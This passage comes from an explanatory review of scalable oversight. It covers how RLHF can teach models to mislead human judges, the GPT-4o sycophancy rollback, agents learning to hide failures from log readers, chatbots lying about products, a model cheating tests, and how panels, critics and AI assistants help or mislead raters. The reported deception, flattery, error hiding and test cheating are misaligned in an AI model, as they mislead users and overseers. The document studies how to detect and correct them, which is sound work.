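| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Judges approved more of the outputs after RLHF, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The judges took as much care as before. Those reading stories used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and those checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

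The judges' comments and labels suggest how the outputs misled them. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer, a clue that people in Si and colleagues' experiment had relied on. After RLHF, it argued more consistently, and its made-up quotations and statistics were more convincing. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read after RLHF, so judges relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

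When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

### A dispute over the reading results

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously criticised the reading results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They went through the experiment's code and found that during training the model received only the first few hundred tokens of stories that average about 5,000. GPT-4o classified about 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as not containing enough to answer the questions. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the model's argument. Without any of the story, it could not check whether a quotation was real, so it could only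 reward arguments that sounded right.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, but gave both models the full stories. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but shortened the stories again, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The shortened stories therefore explain much of the difference, but not all of it.

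Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in its LessWrong version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because real judges often have no time to check a long source. They also say many companies can't afford to train on long texts. The first point is reasonable, and their result is still evidence about what happens when the source of the reward can't check the answer. But the published paper presented the setup as standard practice and didn't mention either restriction. A model that can't see most of the story also has little chance of earning its reward by answering correctly.

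The critics didn't repeat the human part of the experiment, so nobody has shown that people would find the corrected model's wrong answers less convincing. Their objection to the programming results is weaker. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The programming result is the better evidence that training on a judge's habits can produce a model whose errors the judge misses, though it comes from ten students and one small model.

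### The GPT-4o rollback

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from users, rather than paid raters, has already had this effect in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the model began to flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

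OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, as Sharma and colleagues' analysis of preference data would suggest.

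The tests before release did little to expose the problem. OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Since this trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a bias in the ratings would make the trained model look better in the trial too. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive response. It later said this was "the wrong call".

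This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and it gives no figures. OpenAI called the explanation an early assessment, and because the company had changed several things at once, the account can't show how much the ratings contributed. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let such problems block a release.

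### Which errors survive training

Bowkis and colleagues made a more general argument in May 2026 about AI systems that do AI safety research and learn from people's verdicts on that research. They argue that training removes the mistakes reviewers notice and penalise, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be those reviewers are least likely to catch. They did not measure this effect.

Suppose that a model's research contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. If training removes exactly the errors they catch, 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones remain. The total has fallen from 100 to 26, but reviewers who caught 74% of the original errors would catch only about 35% of the remaining ones. A review that finds few errors is therefore weaker evidence than before that the research contains few.

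In this example, 17 errors get past the reviewers after training, down from 26 before. That number would rise only if training encouraged subtle errors instead of just leaving them in place. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment suggests that this can happen, but nobody knows how often it does in AI research. Bowkis and colleagues cite companies' own reports of bad behaviour on hard tasks. On impossible coding tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. But Bowkis and colleagues admit that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

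They also point out that systems trained on the same reward model will share its biases. Ten systems' reports that a new model is safe would be strong evidence if their errors were independent. But if all ten systems learned to make an assumption that reviewers like, their reports may provide little more evidence than one.

### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal a bias

Developers can try to collect better verdicts. They can also keep the flawed verdicts, model how the judge errs, and work out what the judge would have preferred without the error. LMSYS's style regression takes the second approach for length.

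Doing this requires separating what judges want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that this is impossible from behaviour alone. The paper describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

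Suppose that a judge always picks the longer of two answers. Several explanations fit:

- The judge wants long answers and chooses perfectly.
- The judge wants short answers and always does the opposite of what would achieve this.
- The judge wants nothing in particular and picks long answers out of habit.
- The judge wants correct answers and wrongly takes length as a sign of correctness.

Watching the judge for longer won't show which of the four explanations is right if they all predict the same choices. Yet the explanations require very different AI systems. Under the first, the judge would be happiest with long answers, and under the second, with short ones. Under the fourth, the judge needs an AI that ignores their apparent taste.

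Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit the evidence, doesn't solve the problem. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The first three explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour. The fourth, which most people would find the most sensible, also has to describe a goal and a particular bias, so it is probably longer. Any explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the person has the opposite goal and pursues it in the opposite way.

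Part of this argument is informal, because it depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language. The more basic result, that any goal is compatible with any behaviour, is simple to prove, because there is a possible planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. Without further assumptions, an AI that acts on its best guess about people's goals might therefore do at least half as badly as the worst possible policy.

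Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we have to add assumptions that we cannot get from observing behaviour. People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. When answers can be verified, it is natural to assume that judges who earn a bonus for finding the correct answer want to find it. Researchers can then count every departure from ground truth as an error and measure the direction in which judges tend to err. To apply that measurement to questions without a known answer, they must also assume that judges err in the same way on those questions.

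### Judges who see only part of what happened

Some errors are easier to model because they come from something the judge couldn't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies judges who see only part of an AI agent's work and guess the rest. In one example, an agent's task is to install software, and the judge reads a log of what it did. The agent can attempt the installation openly, attempt it with a command that hides error messages, or skip it. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the judge can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure.

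Here is a version with made-up values. A successful installation is worth 6, a failure shown in the log is worth −4, a hidden failure is worth −6, and skipping is worth 0. An attempt succeeds half the time. When the log shows neither a success nor a failure, the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it skipped the installation, so the judge estimates the outcome is worth −0.6.

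| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts it openly | 1 | 1 |
| Attempts it and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Skips it | 0 | −0.6 |

The best choice is to attempt the installation openly, but an agent trained on this judge's feedback will learn to hide errors. The judge reasons carefully, and every verdict follows from the judge's beliefs, but those beliefs become badly wrong during training. Once the agent always hides its errors, every silent log is the result of a hidden failure. With these values, the judge would have to suspect a hidden failure more than two-thirds of the time to stop the agent from learning to hide errors.

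Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the agent makes the judge overestimate its work by more than the best possible agent would, and looks better as a result. Judges can also be too suspicious. If a judge assumes that an empty log means the agent did nothing, an agent that has installed everything correctly may learn to print pages of detail that the judge would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the agent does worse work to avoid being underrated. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the judge sees, and the truly best agents don't look best, then an agent trained to look best must show at least one of these faults.

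Now suppose the developer knows the judge's beliefs. The judge values the silent log at −0.6 and gives hidden failures a weight of only 0.1 in that judgement. If skipping is worth 0, a hidden failure must be worth −0.6/0.1, or −6. The developer can then calculate that hiding errors is worth 0 on average and train the agent to work openly.

If the developer instead thinks the judge suspects a hidden failure 20% of the time, the calculation gives −0.6/0.2, or −3. Hiding errors then seems to be worth 1.5, which is more than working openly, so the corrected training still teaches the agent to hide them. The correction fails because the developer is right about the direction of the judge's mistake but doesn't estimate its size accurately enough.

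Even perfect knowledge of the judge's beliefs may not be enough to identify the true values. The same −0.6 would result if skipping were worth −1 and a hidden failure were worth +3, and hiding errors would then be worth 4.5. Comparing more logs can't rule these values out, because both events always leave the same silent log. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity, and show that choosing the wrong values from those that fit the feedback can produce a worse agent than ordinary RLHF would.

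They tried the correction on four small simulated problems. Ordinary training found the best behaviour in none of them, while training that used the simulated judge's exact beliefs found it in three. Ambiguity remained in the fourth problem and in one of the three successes, and they attribute that success to luck. They prove that, when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only limited errors in the inferred values. That limit can still be high if the feedback reveals little about the event that matters, for example when a judge thinks hidden failures have only a 10% chance of occurring.

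### Crediting what the judge believed

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) models a judge's beliefs about features, such as whether a program works or whether an agent finished its task. It uses features because no judge assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events behind a long log. In this model, the true value of a behaviour is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the judge cares about it. The judge's verdict is the same weighted sum, but calculated from the features the judge believes are present.

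In an early experiment, human judges watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only hovering in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. Ordinary training reinforces the hovering. If developers know the judge believed the hand was grasping the ball, they can credit the reward to grasping instead and use the mistaken verdict as evidence of what the judge wants.

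This works fully only if the judge's beliefs vary enough. Suppose a judge thinks every readable program works and every unreadable one fails. The verdicts show how much the judge values readability and working code together, but not separately. A developer who guesses wrong might train a model to write readable programs that don't work. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the judge's beliefs about different observations cover, in a precise mathematical sense, all possible combinations of features.

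Developers don't know which features a judge has in mind either. Lang and Forré show that a richer model of the judge can replace the true one, as long as a suitable linear map converts its features into the judge's. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may already contain most of the concepts people use. But the richer model must also match what the judge believes on each occasion. If a judge saw that the hand had missed the ball and rewarded it for getting close, developers using a model that attributes the reward to grasping would misinterpret an accurate verdict. The work is theoretical, and nobody has yet shown that such a model of real judges can be built well enough to improve training.

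Other approaches need less detailed knowledge of the judge's beliefs. Training by debate rewards an opposing AI for pointing out the hidden error, and some of the theory behind debate assumes only a limit on how many questions judges get wrong.

### Estimating how reliable a verdict is

A less ambitious correction is to estimate how far to trust each verdict. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, from a 2024 workshop, adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's choice is likely to match what the rater really wants. One simple way to write such an adjustment is:

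P(A preferred to B) = σ(w · (r_A − r_B))

Here r is the reward for each answer and w is the reliability of the verdict. When w is 0, the rater is guessing, so the verdict provides no information. When w is small, the rater chooses each answer about equally often even if one is much better, so a near-even split doesn't necessarily mean that the rater hardly cares about the difference.

Suppose raters easily spot factual errors in short answers but usually miss them in long technical ones. An ordinary reward model trained on both would give factual accuracy only moderate weight. A model that accounts for the unreliable verdicts on technical answers can learn from the short answers how much people care about accuracy. In tests where raters were likely to be unreliable, the workshop study's method produced reward models that gave factual accuracy more weight than those produced by existing methods.

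This correction assumes that unreliable verdicts are noisy, and it can fail when they are biased. If 60% of raters prefer a misleading answer, any positive w still gives that answer the higher reward. Underestimating w increases its estimated advantage, from 0.41 when w is 1 to 0.81 when w is 0.5, because with a lower w, the observed preference is taken to be a stronger one partly hidden by noise. Only a negative w would reverse the ranking, and the developer could justify one only by knowing that these raters tend to be wrong on this kind of question.

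Developers can introduce the same problem when they estimate how reliable each rater is. If they measure reliability by agreement with other raters, and nine out of ten raters share a misconception, the one rater who is right will look the least reliable. Testing raters on questions with known answers avoids this, as long as raters are about as reliable on those questions as on the ones developers need them to judge.

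### Judging after the outcome

Some verdicts are wrong because the judge has to predict how things will turn out. A customer may rate a shopping assistant highly after a pleasant conversation, then find that the television it recommended lacks a feature they needed. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose asking for the verdict only after the judge has seen the outcome. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so they have an AI model simulate what the customer does and what happens next, and show the judge this simulation instead.

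Liang and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated shop with three products. The chatbot could see the products' features, but the customer had to ask about them. Buying nothing was worth 0 to the customer, buying a product that lacked a required feature was worth −1, and buying a suitable product was worth up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable one. If a customer wants an 8K television and the shop has none, an honest chatbot leaves the customer with 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that the shop has one, the customer is pleased at first but ends up with −1 after buying it.

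When Liang and colleagues trained a small model on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while the true value of their purchases fell, ending below zero. When the judge saw the outcome before rating, both rose and the true value ended above zero. In one example, the model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did, while the one trained with hindsight said none of the products did. The same pattern appeared in restaurant recommendations and advice about courses.

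The effects extended beyond shopping to TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Liang and colleagues found that training the shopping models with hindsight improved their scores, while training them on immediate ratings lowered their scores.

A larger AI model played both the customer and the judge during training, so these results mainly show how a chatbot learns to exploit an AI judge. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with people, who made better choices with the chatbots trained with hindsight and were more satisfied with them.

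The simulator can make mistakes without rewarding dishonesty, as long as those mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said. If the simulator isn't given the chatbot's claim that a television has 8K resolution, the claim can't change the simulated picture quality, and the chatbot gains nothing by lying. But the simulator's mistakes can still distort training in other ways. If its televisions never break down, a chatbot will do well by recommending the cheapest ones, however unreliable they are in real life.

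The judge must also be able to recognise a bad outcome, and the simulation must run long enough to reach it. This is easy with a missing feature on a television, but much harder with a contract whose flaw matters only if the parties fall out ten years later. If the simulation stopped after one year, the judge would see a satisfied client and reward the flawed advice.

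## Weighting, pooling and assisting judges

Besides correcting the training signal afterwards, developers can try to collect better verdicts. They can give confident judges more weight, combine several judges' verdicts, or give each judge an AI assistant. All three methods can remove errors, but they are much less effective against errors that judges share with each other or with the assistant.

### Weighting verdicts by confidence

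Suppose two judges say that a program works and are each 60% sure, while a third says it doesn't and is 90% sure. A majority vote accepts the program. But if the judges' confidence is accurate, their errors are independent and the program was equally likely to work or not, the third judge should win. The first two together give odds of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, that the program works. The third gives odds of 9 to 1 that it doesn't, so the combined odds are 4 to 1 against it. Multiplying the odds is the same as giving each vote this weight, where c is the judge's confidence:

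weight = ln(c / (1 − c))

A judge who is 60% sure gets a weight of 0.41, one who is 90% sure gets 2.20, and one who is guessing gets 0.

*Joint perceptual decision-making* describes an experiment by Bahrami and colleagues (2010) in which two people at separate screens saw two displays of six striped patches, each for 85 milliseconds. One patch in one display had higher contrast than the rest, and each person said which display contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they agreed on an answer. According to *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, the pairs' decisions were significantly better than those of the better member alone. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* explains that pairs gain by sharing their confidence because people are often more confident when they are right.

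This works less well when one person is a much worse judge. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* gives the example of two cricket umpires who disagree about whether a bowler's foot crossed the line. Each has a noisy impression of where the foot landed. Suppose each umpire's confidence is the strength of that impression divided by its usual noise, and they choose the side with the greater total confidence. If their individual sensitivities are S₁ and S₂, the pair's sensitivity is:

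(S₁ + S₂) / √2

Two equally sensitive judges are together 1.41 times as sensitive as either alone. If one is only a third as sensitive as the other, the pair is 0.94 times as sensitive as the better judge, who should therefore decide alone. The pair does worse because the weaker judge's "I'm sure" counts as much as the better judge's. If they also took each other's reliability into account, the best weighting would give a sensitivity of √(S₁² + S₂²), where S₁ and S₂ are their individual sensitivities. This is never lower than the better judge's sensitivity.

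Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, found a similar pattern in 29 pairs of men doing a task like Bahrami's. They calculated how each pair would have done by always taking the more confident person's answer. This rule beat the better member when the other was more than about 60% as sensitive, and did worse otherwise. When the two members differed a lot, their actual joint decisions were better than the rule's. The pairs tended to follow the person whose confidence was the better guide to accuracy.

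Rescaling everyone's confidence to the same average and spread slightly improved the rule for similar pairs but made it worse for dissimilar ones. Some people were more confident because they were better at the task, and rescaling hid this.

AISI lists the use of confidence in AI training as an open question. Developers could give less weight to a rater's less certain choices, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. This may be harder than it looks from the visual experiments, where confidence tracked accuracy, though only weakly. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy among the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study and the participants in the detective-story experiment.

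Weighting votes by confidence reduces the influence of judges who know they are guessing, but it makes the result worse when judges are confidently wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 judges choose a fluent wrong answer and are 80% sure, while the other 40 choose the right answer and are 65% sure. The wrong answer wins 60% of the ordinary vote and 77% of the weighted vote.

### How many judges a panel is worth

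Pooling doesn't require judges to know how reliable they are. If their errors are independent, a large panel can be far more accurate than any member, as in the earlier example of 101 judges. But people with similar training and blind spots tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose each judge's verdict has a variance of s², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of n verdicts then has this variance:

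(s² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

This is the variance we would get from a smaller number of independent judges, known as the effective number:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 25 judges with a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of judges is 25/5.8, or about 4.3. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 5 in this case.

| Judges | Effective number, ρ = 0.05 | Effective number, ρ = 0.2 | Effective number, ρ = 0.4 |
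|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 11.4 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2.5 |

Even this is too optimistic about systematic error, because the formula covers only how much the panel's average varies. Suppose judges score answers out of 100 and overrate polished answers by 10 points on average, with individual scores varying around that by a standard deviation of 20. The expected squared error of the panel's average is the squared bias plus the variance:

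10² + 20² / n_eff

The typical error is the square root of this, about 22 points for a single judge and 14 for the panel of 25. With an unlimited number of fully independent judges, it would still be 10 points, the size of the shared bias.

When verdicts are either right or wrong, researchers can calculate ρ from which questions each judge gets wrong. Mistakes that many judges make on the same questions raise ρ, so a low n_eff can be a sign of shared errors. But a panel with a high n_eff can still be inaccurate, as in the earlier example of judges who were each right 40% of the time.

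Pooling people's judgments helps in practice. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online raters checked whether AI-written sentences were accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes, with an average of 5.5 raters each, were right 80.6% of the time. If five such raters made independent errors and every sentence were equally hard, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. The raters must therefore have tended to misjudge the same sentences.

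### Panels of AI judges

Developers often use panels of AI models as judges, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers. The models decided whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges.

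The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. The highest correlations were between models from different companies, so using models from several companies doesn't ensure independence. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

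The correct answer in this test was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But Kohli found a similar effective number, 1.99, on a set of preference questions with fixed answers. On those questions, the panel was right 92.7% of the time and its best member was right 95.5% of the time.

Kohli also estimated that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the sentence tasks, which implies a correlation of only 0.08 to 0.16. This comparison favours people, because the majority of the same group defined the right answers. People's errors are still plausibly more varied than models' errors. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, Google's model, but only 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. By the formula, two models with a correlation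 of 0.60 are worth 1.25 independent judges, while a model and a human panel are worth 1.42.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, found even less benefit from AI panels. They gave 16 small models the reference answers and asked whether solutions to maths, science and general reasoning questions were correct. The best single model was right 89.55% of the time. They then tried all ten panels of three from the top five models, and the best panel was right 89.61% of the time. That gain of 0.06 percentage points is smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement, and picking the best of ten panels after seeing the results makes panels look better than they are.

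Laddha and colleagues explain that the top judges share most of their mistakes. Panels might gain more from models with less similar errors, but choosing them requires knowing which questions each model gets wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat lower correlation, 0.206, among ten openly available models, so the ten together were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Differences in developer, instructions or training didn't remove the shared errors.

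More sophisticated ways of counting judges' votes don't help much. Kohli tried giving more accurate judges more weight, and also tried a standard method that estimates each judge's error rate from the pattern of agreement among judges. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy that independent judges would have achieved.

### Discussion before the verdict

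If one judge has noticed a fabricated quotation and four have not, a majority vote discards what that judge noticed. In a discussion, that judge can point out the fabrication to the others. AISI cites Navajas and colleagues (2018) for the finding that discussion can have an outsize effect on a group's accuracy, and asks whether raters who discuss their preferences first would provide better training signals.

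Discussion can also spread a mistake, because a confident judge may talk the others out of a correct verdict. Even when it doesn't, the judges' later votes are no longer independent, so agreement among five people is weaker evidence after a discussion than without one. A developer could keep some independence by recording private verdicts first, or by having several small groups discuss the question separately and then pooling the groups' answers.

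Talking may add little when judges have no reasons to exchange. In the experiment by Bang and colleagues, which used brief flashes of striped patches, 15 pairs could discuss their disagreements, while the other 14 saw only each other's answers and confidence. The two groups didn't differ significantly on any main measure, though with so few pairs the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. People can say little about such a flash beyond how sure they are, whereas judges of a proof or a legal argument have much more to tell each other.

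Discussion made AI judges less accurate in the study by Laddha and colleagues. Three judges gave verdicts, read each other's reasons and reconsidered for up to five rounds. The best group used one model for all three judges and was right 87.04% of the time, compared with 87.81% for that model on its own. Groups of different models scored at least 3.29 percentage points below their strongest member. Laddha and colleagues think a judge who is confident but wrong can persuade one who was right, and that a choice between "correct" and "incorrect" gives judges little to discuss. They tested one discussion procedure, so the result may not hold for others.

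### Critiques written by an AI

As a form of rater assistance, researchers have trained AI critics to point out possible errors to human judges, because checking a suspicious line of code is easier than finding it among five hundred others.

Suppose half of the programs in a batch contain a bug. A critic identifies the real bug in 80% of the faulty programs and reports a nonexistent one in 30% of the sound programs. A judge who believes every criticism and accepts every other program is right 75% of the time, the same as the critic. If the judge instead confirms all the real bugs the critic reports and rejects 60% of the false reports, accuracy rises to 84%. The critic therefore helps most when the judge can check its criticisms. In both cases, the judge still misses the 20% of bugs that the critic misses, and the absence of criticism may discourage the judge from looking for them.

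McAleese and colleagues described a critic of this kind, CriticGPT, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They found that a critic that reports more of the real problems also tends to report more false ones. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with CriticGPT did no better than it did alone.

In her July 2024 talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers described an assistant that she and her colleagues at Google DeepMind were building to help people check facts. She warned that an assistant can raise average accuracy while making people worse on the cases it gets wrong. People may also ignore it when it is right. She had no results to report yet, but experiments by Jain and colleagues the following year tested which kinds of help avoid these problems.

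### Letting the AI decide the cases it is sure about

Jain and colleagues combined assistance with hybridisation, in which the AI rates some cases and people rate the others. Their AI rater searched the web and judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, 50 times each. The researchers measured its confidence in each sentence's rating as the share of the 50 judgements that gave the most common verdict. If that share was 62% or less, they used the majority vote of human raters instead.

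| Sentences | AI's accuracy | People's accuracy (majority vote) |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| The 280 on which the AI was least confident | 60.5% | 71.3% |

People were worse than the AI overall but better on the 280 sentences that it found hardest. The gain from hybridisation is the share of cases that go to people multiplied by their advantage on those cases:

(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points

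This raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones. But a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

They then tested nine kinds of assistance on the hard sentences. Only one significantly improved people's overall individual accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. In that one, people saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the AI was wrong, they did no worse than people without help.

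Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than unassisted raters. Raters who saw two opposing sets of reasoning and verdicts avoided this harm, but did no better than unassisted raters when the AI was right. People could judge the evidence for themselves, as they could with the Wikipedia passages in Si and colleagues' study.

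In a follow-up with more raters per sentence, the majority vote of people who saw the evidence was 84.5% accurate on the 280 sentences. Using their verdicts raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%, from 89.3% with unassisted people. But the 89.3% came from an earlier round, and people from the earlier rounds could take part again in the follow-up, so some of the two-point gain may come from practice.

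A third round makes this more likely. By then, unassisted raters judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round, and showing raters the evidence no longer helped significantly. Assistance that included the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers must keep adapting assistance as raters improve.

Hybridisation also misses errors the AI makes with confidence, because those cases never reach a person. If a misconception leads to the same wrong verdict all 50 times, the AI's confidence is 100%. A developer could send a random sample of high-confidence cases to people to see how often this happens, but the people might share the misconception.

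### Why later attempts gained less

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tried hybridisation on a wider range of questions, including specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the 952 test questions, and the majority vote of people on 49.9%. The best combination reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than GPT-5-mini alone. The study was far too small to show whether such a small gain was real.

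People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, which limited how much hybridisation could achieve. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were, and no better than chance on the three deception tasks. On a set of questions where the AI's confidence was particularly low, people were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%, so sending all of these questions to people would lower accuracy.

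When people saw the AI's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy on this set rose to 38.3%. Most of the gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 points. On questions it had answered incorrectly, they improved by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. People tended to fixate on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

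Xu and colleagues also had the AI divide questions into smaller ones and pass those on which its confidence was low to people. This helped with long stories but not with deception. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI produced questions about gardening but none about whether the speaker was being deceptive, so a judge could answer them all correctly and still miss the deception.

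In October 2026, Shi and colleagues reported a similar test on the larger set of tasks described earlier, where unaided panels of three people did almost as well as Sonnet. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so always choosing whichever was right would raise accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%.

No method the researchers tried consistently came close to this. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human or AI rater. Even with the routing rule that did best on the test for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below the people or the AI, whichever did better. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That is useful, but not enough to reliably identify the cases where people should overrule Sonnet.

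Assistance had more worrying effects. In one version, people saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short explanation. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in its high-confidence answers.

| Human panels | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy when the model was wrong, without help | Accuracy when the model was wrong, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.5% | – | – |
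| Three answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Parts of the task from Gemini | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Gemini's help raised overall accuracy by two points, but the panels caught far fewer of the model's errors. Their accuracy at recognising detailed unsafe plans by AI agents also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's. A developer who used the assisted verdicts for training would be more likely to reward the model's existing mistakes.

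Shi and colleagues warn that the groups with and without help weren't a proper randomised comparison, so other differences may explain part of the fall. Each method also used a different model, so we can't tell from the results whether the method or the model mattered more. Neither assistant had web search, which may have made them worse at factual questions. But the pattern fits the studies of automation bias, and Xu and colleagues likewise found that help was most useful when the AI was already right.

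### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

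The pattern reverses when people are better at the task than the AI:

| Better alone | Combination compared with the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|
| People | +0.46 |
| AI | −0.54 |

In one set of experiments, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In the same set, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time and the AI again 73%, but together they reached only 69%. In nearly all the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. That would explain why the combination beat the AI alone on birds but not on reviews, though they didn't test this directly.

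The hybridisation results fit this pattern. Jain and colleagues found a set of sentences on which people beat the AI, and people improved the system there. Unaided people did not beat the AI on Xu and colleagues' low-confidence questions. As AI systems improve, developers may find fewer sets of cases where people do better.

The kind of task also mattered. People working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone when they chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), and somewhat better when they created something, such as text or an image (g = 0.19). The second figure comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Most judging of AI outputs is a choice between options, so the negative figure is more relevant here. Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference.

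The comparison is slightly biased against the combinations. When people and AI are about equally good, chance will make one of them look better in a given experiment, and the combination is then compared with that one. But this bias can't explain why the result depends so strongly on whether people or the AI are better at the task.

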